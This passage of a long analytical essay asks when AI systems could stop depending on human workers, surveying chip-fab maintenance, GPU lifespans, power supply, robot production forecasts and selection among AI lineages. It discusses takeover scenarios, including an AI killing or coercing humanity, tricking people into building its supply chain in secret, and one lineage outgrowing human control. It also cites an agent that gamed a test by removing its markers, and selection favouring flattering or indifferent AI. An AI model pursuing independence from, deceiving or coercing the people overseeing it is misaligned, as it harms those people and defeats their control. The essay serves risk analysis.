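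Most of the remaining work is maintenance, which means inspecting, replacing and recalibrating parts before they fail. Shim's April 2026 article for the industry association SEMI, *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation as a Key Enabler*, reports that maintenance still relies heavily on manual work and that more than 97% of component logistics (the packing and moving of parts) isn't designed for robots. SEMI blames a lack of standards, not a lack of technology. SEMI writes standards, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the 97% figure makes it plausible.

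SEMI and two Korean industry bodies also surveyed 79 people at companies such as Intel, Samsung and SK hynix in the summer of 2025. 아시아경제's *반도체 업계 "자동화 8년 걸린다…공정 로봇 도입, PM 표준화부터 이뤄져야* reports that about half expected automated maintenance to take ten years, and that the average answer was 8.23 years, which would be late 2033. Samsung and SK hynix have announced plans for autonomous fabs by 2030, so the staff are more cautious than their employers, though the companies may not mean that maintenance will be automated by then. Samsung describes robots for running lines, moving materials and assembling products, and a factory could have all of these and still employ a lot of people.

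Samsung set up a permanent team in September 2026 to develop robots for its chip fabs. TecnoAndroid's *Samsung prepara i robot per le fabbriche di chip entro il 2028* reports that Samsung wants the robots in its fabs by 2028. They will probably do maintenance first, but the work is at an early stage, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*. The team is still deciding where the robots should travel and how to store parts for them. Lam Research's Dextro, which is already on the market, can install, fasten and clean certain parts that wear out.

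The chipmaker GlobalFoundries is further along with inspection. Two of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots have done more than 90,000 inspections at its Singapore site since April, and 99% of their missions succeeded, according to a Boston Dynamics press release (2026). But inspecting a pump is much easier than repairing it. The two companies will start testing a humanoid robot, Atlas, in early 2027, partly to find out what it would be useful for.

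### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong, and much of this *tacit knowledge* isn't in any textbook. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, also notes that other organisations have struggled to copy this expertise. In the Korean survey's white paper, the industry bodies complain that maintenance depends on workers' experience, that procedures differ from company to company, and that staff record many jobs by hand.

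Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest from textbooks and experiments, though it would do the job badly at first. Lee isn't sure about the profit. Replacing the workers would save their salaries, but he doubts it would make a fab run dramatically faster. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more fabs, since AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make.

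Lee's example also probably overstates the problem, because all the experts vanish before anyone has asked them what they know. In practice they will be there while the robots learn. Samsung has to standardise its maintenance procedures before robots can follow them, so somebody has to write down what the engineers do. Routine jobs will be much easier to record than the repair of a fault that occurs once in five years. An AI system that had never seen such a fault would have to experiment on a machine it couldn't replace.

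### How long would the chips last?

AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, lasts about five to seven years. If everybody disappeared tonight, and GPUs had an average life of six years and a constant risk of failure, the share still working after *t* years would be *e*^(−*t*/6). Half would have failed after 6 × ln 2 years, or about 4.2 years, and nine tenths after about 14.

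The chips may well do better than this. The Titan supercomputer ran more than 18,000 GPUs at a time from 2012 to 2019, and Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* reports how long they lasted. In the best-cooled part of the cabinets, over 95% survived three years. After six years, more than 90% of the GPUs nearest the cold air still worked, as did more than 60% of those furthest from it. If the GPUs had faced a constant risk of failure and lasted six years on average, only 61% would have survived three years and 37% six years. *SSH-Net* (2026) also finds that Titan's GPUs failed sooner at the top of a cabinet than at the bottom, so a chip's life depends partly on cooling.

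A much more pessimistic claim, that GPUs last "three years at the most", is popular online. Goedecke traced it to an anonymous investor's tweet quoting an anonymous Google engineer. Compute Law Blog repeats the claim, but its figures for Meta's training of the Llama 3 model suggest that GPUs last longer. Over 54 days, 16,384 GPUs had 220 failures of the GPU or its memory, an annual failure rate of about 9%.

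Companies also say that old chips keep working. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that GPUs shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilization, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025). Nvidia has a commercial interest in this claim, but Goedecke cites similar claims from Google about its own chips, some of which are eight years old.

None of these chips ran unattended, however. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month in its AI clusters, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If nobody repaired anything, the equipment would stop much sooner than the chips wore out:

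| Evidence | Rate of loss | Time until half is gone |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' average life of 5–7 years | 14–20% a year | 3.5–4.9 years |
| Titan's best-cooled GPUs | At most 40% in six years | 8 years or more |
| Meta's Llama 3 training | About 9% a year | About 7.6 years |
| IBM's clusters, with no repairs | 2–5% a month | 14–34 months |

The times assume that the risk stays constant and that every failure is permanent, but many failures aren't. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois for 855 days. Several common errors ended when engineers reset the GPU or rebooted the server, which could be automated. One memory error went on for 17 days because no monitoring had triggered a reset. But the engineers also replaced GPUs that kept failing, and an AI system would need people or robots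 to do that.

Newer chips may need more attention. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 runs less than a third as long between memory errors as the older A100.

Owners often retire chips that still work. *AI Chip Lifespans* (Princeton CITP, 2025) explains that when electricity is limited, an old chip can cost more to power and cool than its output is worth, because a new one would do several times as much with the same electricity. A lineage stuck with old chips would therefore fall behind its competitors long before the chips broke. This would matter much less after people disappeared, because nobody would be making new chips.

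### Power and cooling would go first

A GPU is useless without electricity, and an H100 can draw more than 700 watts. Power stations need fuel deliveries and repairs, and operators have to match supply to demand every second. If people vanished, demand would fall suddenly and many stations would shut down automatically to avoid damage. Nobody would be there to restart them, clear a fallen tree from a power line or replace a burnt-out transformer.

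Data centres have batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators that usually have fuel for a day or a few days. If the pumps or fans that cool the chips stop, the chips overheat and switch off within minutes. Most data centres would therefore probably shut down within a week. A few near hydroelectric dams might run for months, especially if AI systems could operate the controls remotely. No one has tested any of this, but even a month would be only about one fiftieth of the 4.2 years the chips might last.

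But a chip without power doesn't wear out much. If a few robots later managed to restart a dam, they might find a large stock of usable hardware.

### Would killing everyone be suicide?

AI Impacts uses facts like these to argue against a scenario described by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. He thought that losing a conflict with a sufficiently powerful AI could be as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that killing everyone would be "suicide" for the AI, since nobody would be left to run the grid or make its chips.

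An AI system that planned to work out how to replace the workers it needed would be risking its future on skills it had never tried. If it practised beforehand by making chips or running its own power grid, people would probably notice. It could try to persuade or enslave the workers instead, but AI Impacts thinks that would be hard because there are so many of them in so many countries. An AI with no long-term goals might not care about its own survival, but it would also have less reason to kill everybody to gain power.

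A reader objected that the essay never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so overlooks obvious ways to reduce the difficulty. One is to stockpile chips. If chips last six years on average and fail at a constant rate, every doubling of the stock adds 4.2 years. A system that needed only 1,000 GPUs and started with a million could keep going for about 41 years, if it had power and could swap out the broken ones. This estimate is too generous because real chips wear out with age, though spares on a shelf would age slowly. The need for new chips therefore constrains such a system less than AI Impacts suggests, and much less than the need for electricity and repairs.

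The need for workers would also protect people only from being killed all at once, since an AI could take over and keep them working. Lee can imagine a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do, although he hopes they wouldn't put up with it. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, because somebody has to be at each mine, telephone pole and crawl space. Cotra worries about that number falling, because an AI that needed only a few thousand people might find enough who were willing or could be forced.

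A single AI system that plans far ahead might spare people to save itself. But when many systems compete, a lineage can gain on its rivals by neglecting people, as in the example of the clinic, even when the neglect harms every lineage. The competing systems could end up destroying themselves without any of them choosing to.

### The last one per cent

In 1980 a NASA study group designed a factory for the Moon that would build copies of itself from lunar soil. The engineers had to ask how much of itself the factory could make, which they called *closure*. Closure covers parts, materials and energy, as well as the information needed to put them together. The group expected to send small, hard-to-make items such as microchips and ball bearings from Earth, and called these "vitamin parts".

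Suppose such a factory weighs 100 tonnes and can make 99% of itself. Each copy then needs one tonne from Earth. If the number of factories doubled every year, there would be 1,024 after ten years, and making them would have taken 1,023 tonnes from Earth, about half of it in the final year. If only one tonne arrived each year, there would be 11 factories. A system that makes 99% of its own parts can't keep doubling unless its supply of the last 1% keeps doubling too, however good it gets at making the rest.

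That is still an enormous saving for whoever supplies the last 1%, but the percentage depends heavily on what is measured. Concrete, steel and copper make up most of a data centre's weight, so an AI industry could make 99.9% of its hardware by weight and still depend completely on ASML. NASA's engineers planned to import the microchips, the part an AI population could least do without.

Closure also applies to work. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire a person for the rest and then expand the whole system. If they automated 99% of the work but the industry grew a hundredfold, it would still depend on as many people as before.

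People who supplied the last 1% could also choose whom to supply, which would make targeting easier. It would be hard to tell which AI lineage had paid for a clinic, but a chipmaker knows who its customers are. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, suggests that humanity might delay AI's self-sufficiency to keep this kind of bargaining power, but warns that doing so could entrench hostility between people and AI. He also lists 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, from self-repair to finding raw materials. The list is useful, but its difficulty ratings are weak evidence because they came from chatbots.

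The leverage would disappear if suppliers undercut one another. If a million people could each do the last job and all needed the money, an AI system could ignore anyone who set conditions.

### What robots could do in 2026

Any machine that took over this work would need a body. Humanoid robots get most of the attention because they could, in principle, use tools and buildings designed for people. Estimates of how many manufacturers shipped in the first half of 2026 vary almost twofold:

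- about 19,100, from Smart Analytics Global, as WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports;
- over 22,000, from Counterpoint Research, in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026);
- nearly 25,000 from IDC and 36,000 from Frost & Sullivan, both in World Journal's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026).

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a humanoid. Agibot, the market leader, sells some models on wheels, and its rival Unitree says these don't qualify.

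Counterpoint also looked at what the robots were used for. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives its figures: 33.6% went into entertainment, 27% into research and producing data, 19% into guiding people around public places, 12.8% into manufacturing and 4.9% into logistics. The manufacturing share comes to about 2,800 robots in six months. Smart Analytics Global says that "industrial and commercial applications" took more than 70%. It may be counting entertainment robots as commercial, since Counterpoint's categories other than research and data also add up to about 70%.

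By the third quarter, most of the growth in humanoid robot shipments was coming from theme parks, shops and other places where robots meet the public. Factory and warehouse projects were still mostly trials, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). But some of Agibot's wheeled robots were loading and unloading machines in electronics and car-parts factories, and Galbot's robots had moved from trials to everyday work in pharmacies.

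Cotra and Lee disagree about what is holding robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly their brains, as it was with self-driving cars, and brains are improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also a long way off. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, whereas dancing is comparatively easy for a robot. He also worries that a prototype may run for only an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heals when cut.

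Repairs matter even more if there are no people to do them. If a robot breaks down after every 40 hours of work and another robot needs 10 hours to repair it, a quarter of all robot labour goes to repairs. If each repair took more than 40 hours, the fleet couldn't keep itself going, no matter how many robots it had. Making spare parts would take additional labour.

Lee admits that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do a lot if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. SEMI similarly calls for equipment that robots can handle. The chip industry's robots might therefore need much less dexterity than a plumber does. But Lee expects that specialised machines, with a person nearby to bring parts and fix whatever breaks, will often cost less than humanoids.

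### From barely coping to better off alone

Cotra has proposed a scale for this kind of progress in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. It asks what would happen to the output of an industry if all the people in it stopped working:

- *Adequacy*: machines could just barely produce something without people.
- *Parity*: losing the AI systems would hurt output more than losing the people.
- *Supremacy*: output would rise if the people left.

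She points out that no major industry has reached even adequacy. Farming would probably lose well over 90% of its output without machines, but it would lose all of it without farmers, because the machines would sit idle.

Cotra applies the scale to the production of AI as a whole. For the separate steps, the evidence suggests something like this:

| Step | What could run without people for a while | What would stop it | Place on the scale |
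|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | Crushing, washing, chemical treatment | Breakdowns and missing supplies | Below adequacy |
| Building lithography machines | Very little | Nobody to assemble or align them | Below adequacy |
| Making chips | Moving and processing wafers in modern fabs | Overdue maintenance, supplies left in their boxes | Below adequacy, but the nearest to it in manufacturing |
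| Packaging and installation | Joining and testing chips | Servers that nobody connects | Below adequacy |
| Running a data centre | Moving work away from faults, restarting servers | Broken parts, no power or cooling | Adequate only until parts or power fail |
| Supplying power | Automatic controls, some dams and solar farms | Lack of fuel, storm damage | Below adequacy in nearly all places |

Machines can already do some tasks within a step better without people. People contaminate chip factories, for example, so a fab works better when nobody touches the wafers. But each step needs all its tasks done, and a fab that moves wafers very well will still stop if a worn part isn't replaced.

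It may be hard to tell when an industry reaches adequacy. Cotra says nobody would bother to hand AI research over to AI systems that could only just manage it. The same goes for chip factories, because no company would send its engineers home for a year to test whether robots could run the factory without them. Outsiders could still count how many people each step employs and how often the robots need human help.

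The scale also separates need from usefulness. AI systems would stop strictly needing people once machines reached adequacy at every step, including building and repairing the robots. Those machines might support only a small population of AI, since output could be a tiny fraction of output with people. People would remain useful until supremacy, the point at which human labour would hinder production even if it were free.

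## Forecasts: when machines could do without people, and how fast selection works

No industry has reached even adequacy, so any date for self-sufficient AI is a guess about machines that nobody has built. In their 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra said AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within 10 years, while Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that it will never happen.

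Cotra thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep growing for centuries. She had already written in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems might even become self-sufficient within five years. Giving her forecast and Lee's equal weight puts the chance of self-sufficiency by early 2036 at a quarter or more.

Neither Lee nor Cotra used a formal model. Lee reasons from robots he has written about, and Cotra from how fast AI is improving and how much companies could earn by automating its production.

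### Why their dates are decades apart

Six years before the debate, Lee went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins held them back. He also points to Waymo's self-driving cars. Their software handled 99% of situations about ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Now that the cars work, Waymo still needs years to put enough of them on the road.

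These warnings are fair, but delivering lunch was never very profitable, and a robot that kept a chip factory running could earn its owner far more. Cotra adds that the AI industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology. She doubts that rules, habits or physical bottlenecks would hold the industry back by more than a couple of years once AI systems could run their own supply chain.

She expects research to come first. She guesses in Planned Obsolescence that AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems could then learn to operate robots, mines and chip factories with much less data than today's systems need. This leaves about five of her ten years to build the machines and put them to work.

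Lee thinks five years is too short. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first really good humanoid robot to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones, and he doesn't think anybody is close to the first. Even if AI research went as Cotra expects and produced that robot in 2031, Lee's estimate would put mass deployment in the 2040s or early 2050s.

The forecast dates also depend on what is holding robots back. If Cotra is right that it is mostly their software, improving it could make many existing robots useful at once, whereas better hardware would have to be manufactured for each robot.

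Cotra asked Lee whether we should just extend the trend if robots' bodies were as good as ours and production was doubling every year. He agreed that costs fall predictably as production grows, but he didn't think this solved the problem of repairs. A robot might have to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow had worn out. If nobody could repair such robots, a factory making 10 million a year would keep only about 190,000 working, compared with 100 million if each robot lasted ten years.

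Clara Collier, who interviewed them, also objected that while a chip factory is an obvious thing to automate, its supply chain has thousands of less profitable steps. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn these together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. The analogy is reasonable, but language models had a vast amount of writing to learn from. Collier mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that we don't yet have the sensors to record what a hand feels as it works. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars use radar and lasers because their cameras see less well than eyes.

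Lee also wonders whether machines made of steel and plastic can ever match the human hand, which can heal itself. Aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. He thinks a substitute for the body might need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Cotra thinks such a technology could instead make AI self-sufficient sooner, without large numbers of humanoid robots. Superintelligent systems might direct laboratory work that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. She finds this hard to rule out, but it is the hardest part of her forecast to check because there is no trend to follow.

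For the robot route, she would watch how good robot hands are and how many humanoid robots factories make. She also wants to know whether $100 million could buy an excellent hand today, which would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or money. If general-purpose robotics stagnated for the next couple of years, she would move her date later.

Lee would watch robots' numbers, cost and repairability. He pays special attention to humanoids because a specialised robot usually needs a person nearby to bring it parts or fix it. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. This test has a weakness, because humanoid shipments rose quickly in 2026 but most of the robots went into entertainment, research and guiding visitors. The number of hours a robot works in a factory between repairs would be a better test.

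### People as hands

AI might direct people through earpieces to do physical work. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people at a reasonable cost.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many human workers AI would need. Cotra can imagine millions of robots doing nearly all the physical work while a few thousand people fill the gaps. Lee expects AI to need tens of millions of workers. He replies that if it needed only a thousand humanlike bodies, it could use bad robots and keep replacing them as they broke. If he is right, AI may never go through a long period of needing only a few thousand people.

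The number of workers AI needs affects how much people could demand. Paying 5,000 workers $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, which a large AI company could probably afford, and a small town could house them all under guard. Paying 20 million workers the same would cost $20 trillion a year. Those workers would also need farmers, doctors and teachers, so many other people would be indirectly useful. But 20 million is only one person in 400, so even on Lee's estimate most people would have no direct part in keeping AI running.

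Even if the number of workers stayed high, the earpieces would weaken their position. Almost anyone nearby can replace a person who only follows instructions, whereas an engineer who understands the machine is hard to replace. Workers would also find it harder to favour AI lineages that have treated people well, because someone who hears only the next step may not know which lineage the repair will help.

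### How fast could robots and factories multiply?

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Hadshar and Davidson (2025) also expect a period in which AI directs human workers, the first of three phases. In the second, robots run factories that build more robots and factories, and in the third, machines assemble products atom by atom. A reader objected that their estimate for the first phase relied on workers' quality following a bell curve. If the best workers are many times better than the average one, AI that raised everyone to the level of the best would achieve much more than they estimated.

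In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. Part of the evidence for such speeds comes from biology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions duckweed, which can double its mass in under 48 hours, and a bacterium that reportedly doubles in less than ten minutes. The paper argues that if useful robots could copy themselves as fast as fruit flies do, all of industry might expand at a similar rate.

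Living things such as duckweed show that physics allows very fast copying, but they only have to make more of themselves, while an AI population has to make chips and power stations. Energy also limits how fast such a population could grow. If a solar panel takes a year to generate the energy that went into making it, an economy that ran on such panels couldn't double faster than about every eight months, even if it used all its energy to make more panels. Weekly doubling would need a very different source of power.

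*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates, without relying on speculative technology, how fast the economy could grow if it could also build its own workers and reinvested everything it made. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, used the US government's tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculated that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If half the output went to people instead of being reinvested, doubling would take 20 months.

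Growth would be slower at first, because there are few automated factories. Binder expects the first doubling of the whole economy to take several years. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

These figures give little indication of when any of this might begin, because Binder assumes that AI can already do all the cognitive work people do and can operate robots. He says nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. His tables also measure purchases, so they can show how much a chip factory spends on lithography machines, but not whether anybody outside one Dutch company could learn to build them.

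Binder considers what would happen if people still had to do one task in 20. Workers who had lost their other jobs could move to that task, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That is about 4.3 doublings, which would take four or five years at Binder's fastest growth rate and more than eight if each doubling took two years. People would stay useful during that time, and for a while a growing number would have work.

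Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, start from what factories make now. Their study for the research group Epoch AI estimates production in 2025 and how fast it had been growing:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
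| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière distrust the figure for humanoids, because it is easy to double a tiny number and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. So they also looked at cases where war suddenly raised demand. American production of fighter planes grew 25% a year before the Second World War and almost tripled each year during it. But the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with heavy government funding.

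They then checked what robot makers would run out of first. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision gears called reducers, which let a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing suppliers make enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

Denain and Rivière think that if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. They assume people run everything, and they don't count any help robots might give in building more robots.

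If humanoid production started at 10 million a year and doubled annually, the total made after 2030 would reach 100 million by about the end of 2033. If it started at 2 million a year and doubled every two years, the total would not reach 100 million until 2039. So if the robots were good enough by 2027 and lasted for years, manufacturing alone would not rule out Cotra's date. She and Lee disagree about whether the robots will be good enough and last long enough.

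*When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) models robots as a population, fitting a growth equation to a Morgan Stanley scenario in which a billion humanoids are in use by 2050. If that trend continued, there would be about 4 billion humanoids in 2100, compared with 10 billion people. If robots also began helping to make robots in 2050, they might equal people in number between about 2083 and 2100.

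These dates depend heavily on the bank's scenario and on its starting figure of 10,000 humanoids in 2025, which already looks low if factories made 16,000 that year. The model's threshold is more useful than its dates: robot-made production sustains itself only if each robot adds more than one new robot before it wears out. A robot that lasts five years must therefore add more than a fifth of a robot per year, and one that lasts six months must add more than two per year. A huge population of robots could still need people if it fell short of this rate, even if a much smaller population met it.

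### How many cycles selection needs

If a variant makes up 1% of all instances and leaves 10% more successors than its rivals in each training-deployment cycle, its ratio to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a tenth each cycle. It reaches half the population after ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48, cycles, which would take 12 years if a cycle lasts three months and 48 years if it lasts a year. With a 50% advantage, the variant needs about 11 cycles. Lineage A in the data-centre example, which had an advantage of one third, would need about 16 cycles if it started at 1%.

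The table shows how far such a variant would have spread by the end of Cotra's ten years and by Lee's median date:

| Advantage per cycle | Length of cycle | Share after 10 years | Share after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 months | 31% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 1 year | 2.6% | 54% |
| 50% | 3 months | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 1 year | 37% | Over 99.9% |

If Cotra is right, a weak advantage may not have had time to matter much when AI stops needing people, but if Lee is right, even weak selection will probably have had most of its effect by then. A late date is therefore less comforting than it sounds, because the up to 200 cycles in fifty years that people could use to breed helpful systems could also let a market that rewards flattery breed flattering ones.

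The arithmetic assumes a constant advantage and many independent decisions about what to copy. A single company can move much faster, as OpenAI did when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for most of its users at once. It can also reverse the change. A variant that starts at one in a million takes longer to spread, needing about 145 cycles to reach half with a 10% advantage.

Deliberate redesign can shorten the wait. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao imagine a population whose members each choose between two actions. Only one action works in any generation, and those who chose the other leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if it splits its members between the actions in proportion to how often each one works. Conditions then change, so that an action that used to work 40% of the time works 60% of the time. Only one individual in 10,000 already has the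 new mix. Lo and Zhao simulated how long the population takes to eliminate 99% of the growth it loses by being badly adapted:

- With Darwinian selection alone, it takes about 145 generations.
- If the badly adapted lineage also learns, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and passing on the result, it takes 22.
- If that lineage also tries out a modified version of itself in each generation, which closes up to half the gap before the learning begins, it takes 6.2.

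At three months per generation, these times are 36 years, five and a half years and about a year and a half.

Selection alone is slow mainly because a rare type takes time to spread. Lo and Zhao call this delay the *seed penalty*, and with their numbers it grows by about 28 generations for each tenfold drop in the type's starting share. A lineage that learns can improve without this delay, but weak learning can be slower than no learning at all. If learning closes only 1% of the gap per generation, the population takes 223 generations, because the majority improves just enough to avoid being replaced by the better type.

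The precise numbers come from an artificial example, and the model makes redesign look easy because it assumes that every modified version moves in the right direction and that an outside evaluator can tell which version is best. Real developers often try changes that make an AI system worse. If each trial takes a lot of compute, it is also better to run fewer of them, so scarce compute would slow this kind of evolution.

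Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The redesigned lineage then approaches the wrong behaviour as quickly as it would have approached the right one, and trying more versions speeds this up. They cite an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

In their model, natural selection eventually corrects the mistake by favouring the lineage that really grows fastest. They present this as a kind of independent feedback, but "right" in the model means good for growth. If people deliberately bred AI systems to do some unprofitable good, selection would correct that too, though perhaps very slowly. If doing that good reduced growth by half a per cent per cycle, a rival that didn't do it and started at one in 10,000 would need about 1,850 cycles to catch up, or more than 460 years at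 three months each.

### Before the hardware or after?

Some traits that would help AI do without people are already profitable. Companies deliberately choose systems that need less supervision and fewer technicians because they are cheaper to run. This selects for independence, much as breeders select for traits in animals, and it can happen before robots are able to run a mine.

Selection can also reduce AI systems' dependence on people without anyone planning it. In Lo and Zhao's model of targeting, lineages may do better by investing in repairing themselves than by serving people. Growth in the number of AI systems can have a similar effect. Suppose technicians can restart 100 failed systems a day and always begin with the ones that have helped people. If 100 helpful systems fail each day, all of them are restarted. If 10,000 fail, only 1% are restarted, so being helpful gives a system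 almost no protection, even though no system has learned to repair itself.

Indifference to people could also spread early, for the reason given in premise 4. A system that drops a service nobody notices or pays for saves compute even while people still run the power stations. This indifference might cause little visible harm at first, because the system would still have to please its customers in the ways they notice. It could do much more damage once the system no longer needed them.

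Other traits would be useless or harmful to a lineage now. An AI that refused to deal with chipmakers would soon have no new chips. The ability to run a quartz mine without people is useless if there are no robots to do the work. Selection can't favour a trait for its usefulness ten years from now, so these traits should stay rare until the hardware exists, unless they come with something that is already useful. Skill at operating computers, for example, helps with ordinary work and would also help an AI manage a factory.

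An AI that plans ahead could prepare for the change without waiting for selection. Cotra suggests in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems might become self-sufficient partly by tricking or forcing people into building what the systems need, perhaps in secret. Once the missing skills became useful, lineages that designed their own successors could also add those skills within a few cycles.

Selection could become much stronger after that point. Suppose one lineage controls 1% of all compute and can build its own factories, while its rivals can't grow because they depend on a fixed number of human workers. The independent lineage would have as much compute as all its rivals combined after 6.6 doublings. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, this would take between six and seven years, which might give people time to cut off its supplies or tax it. At the rate of one doubling a week that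 Davidson and MacAskill discuss, it would take less than seven weeks.
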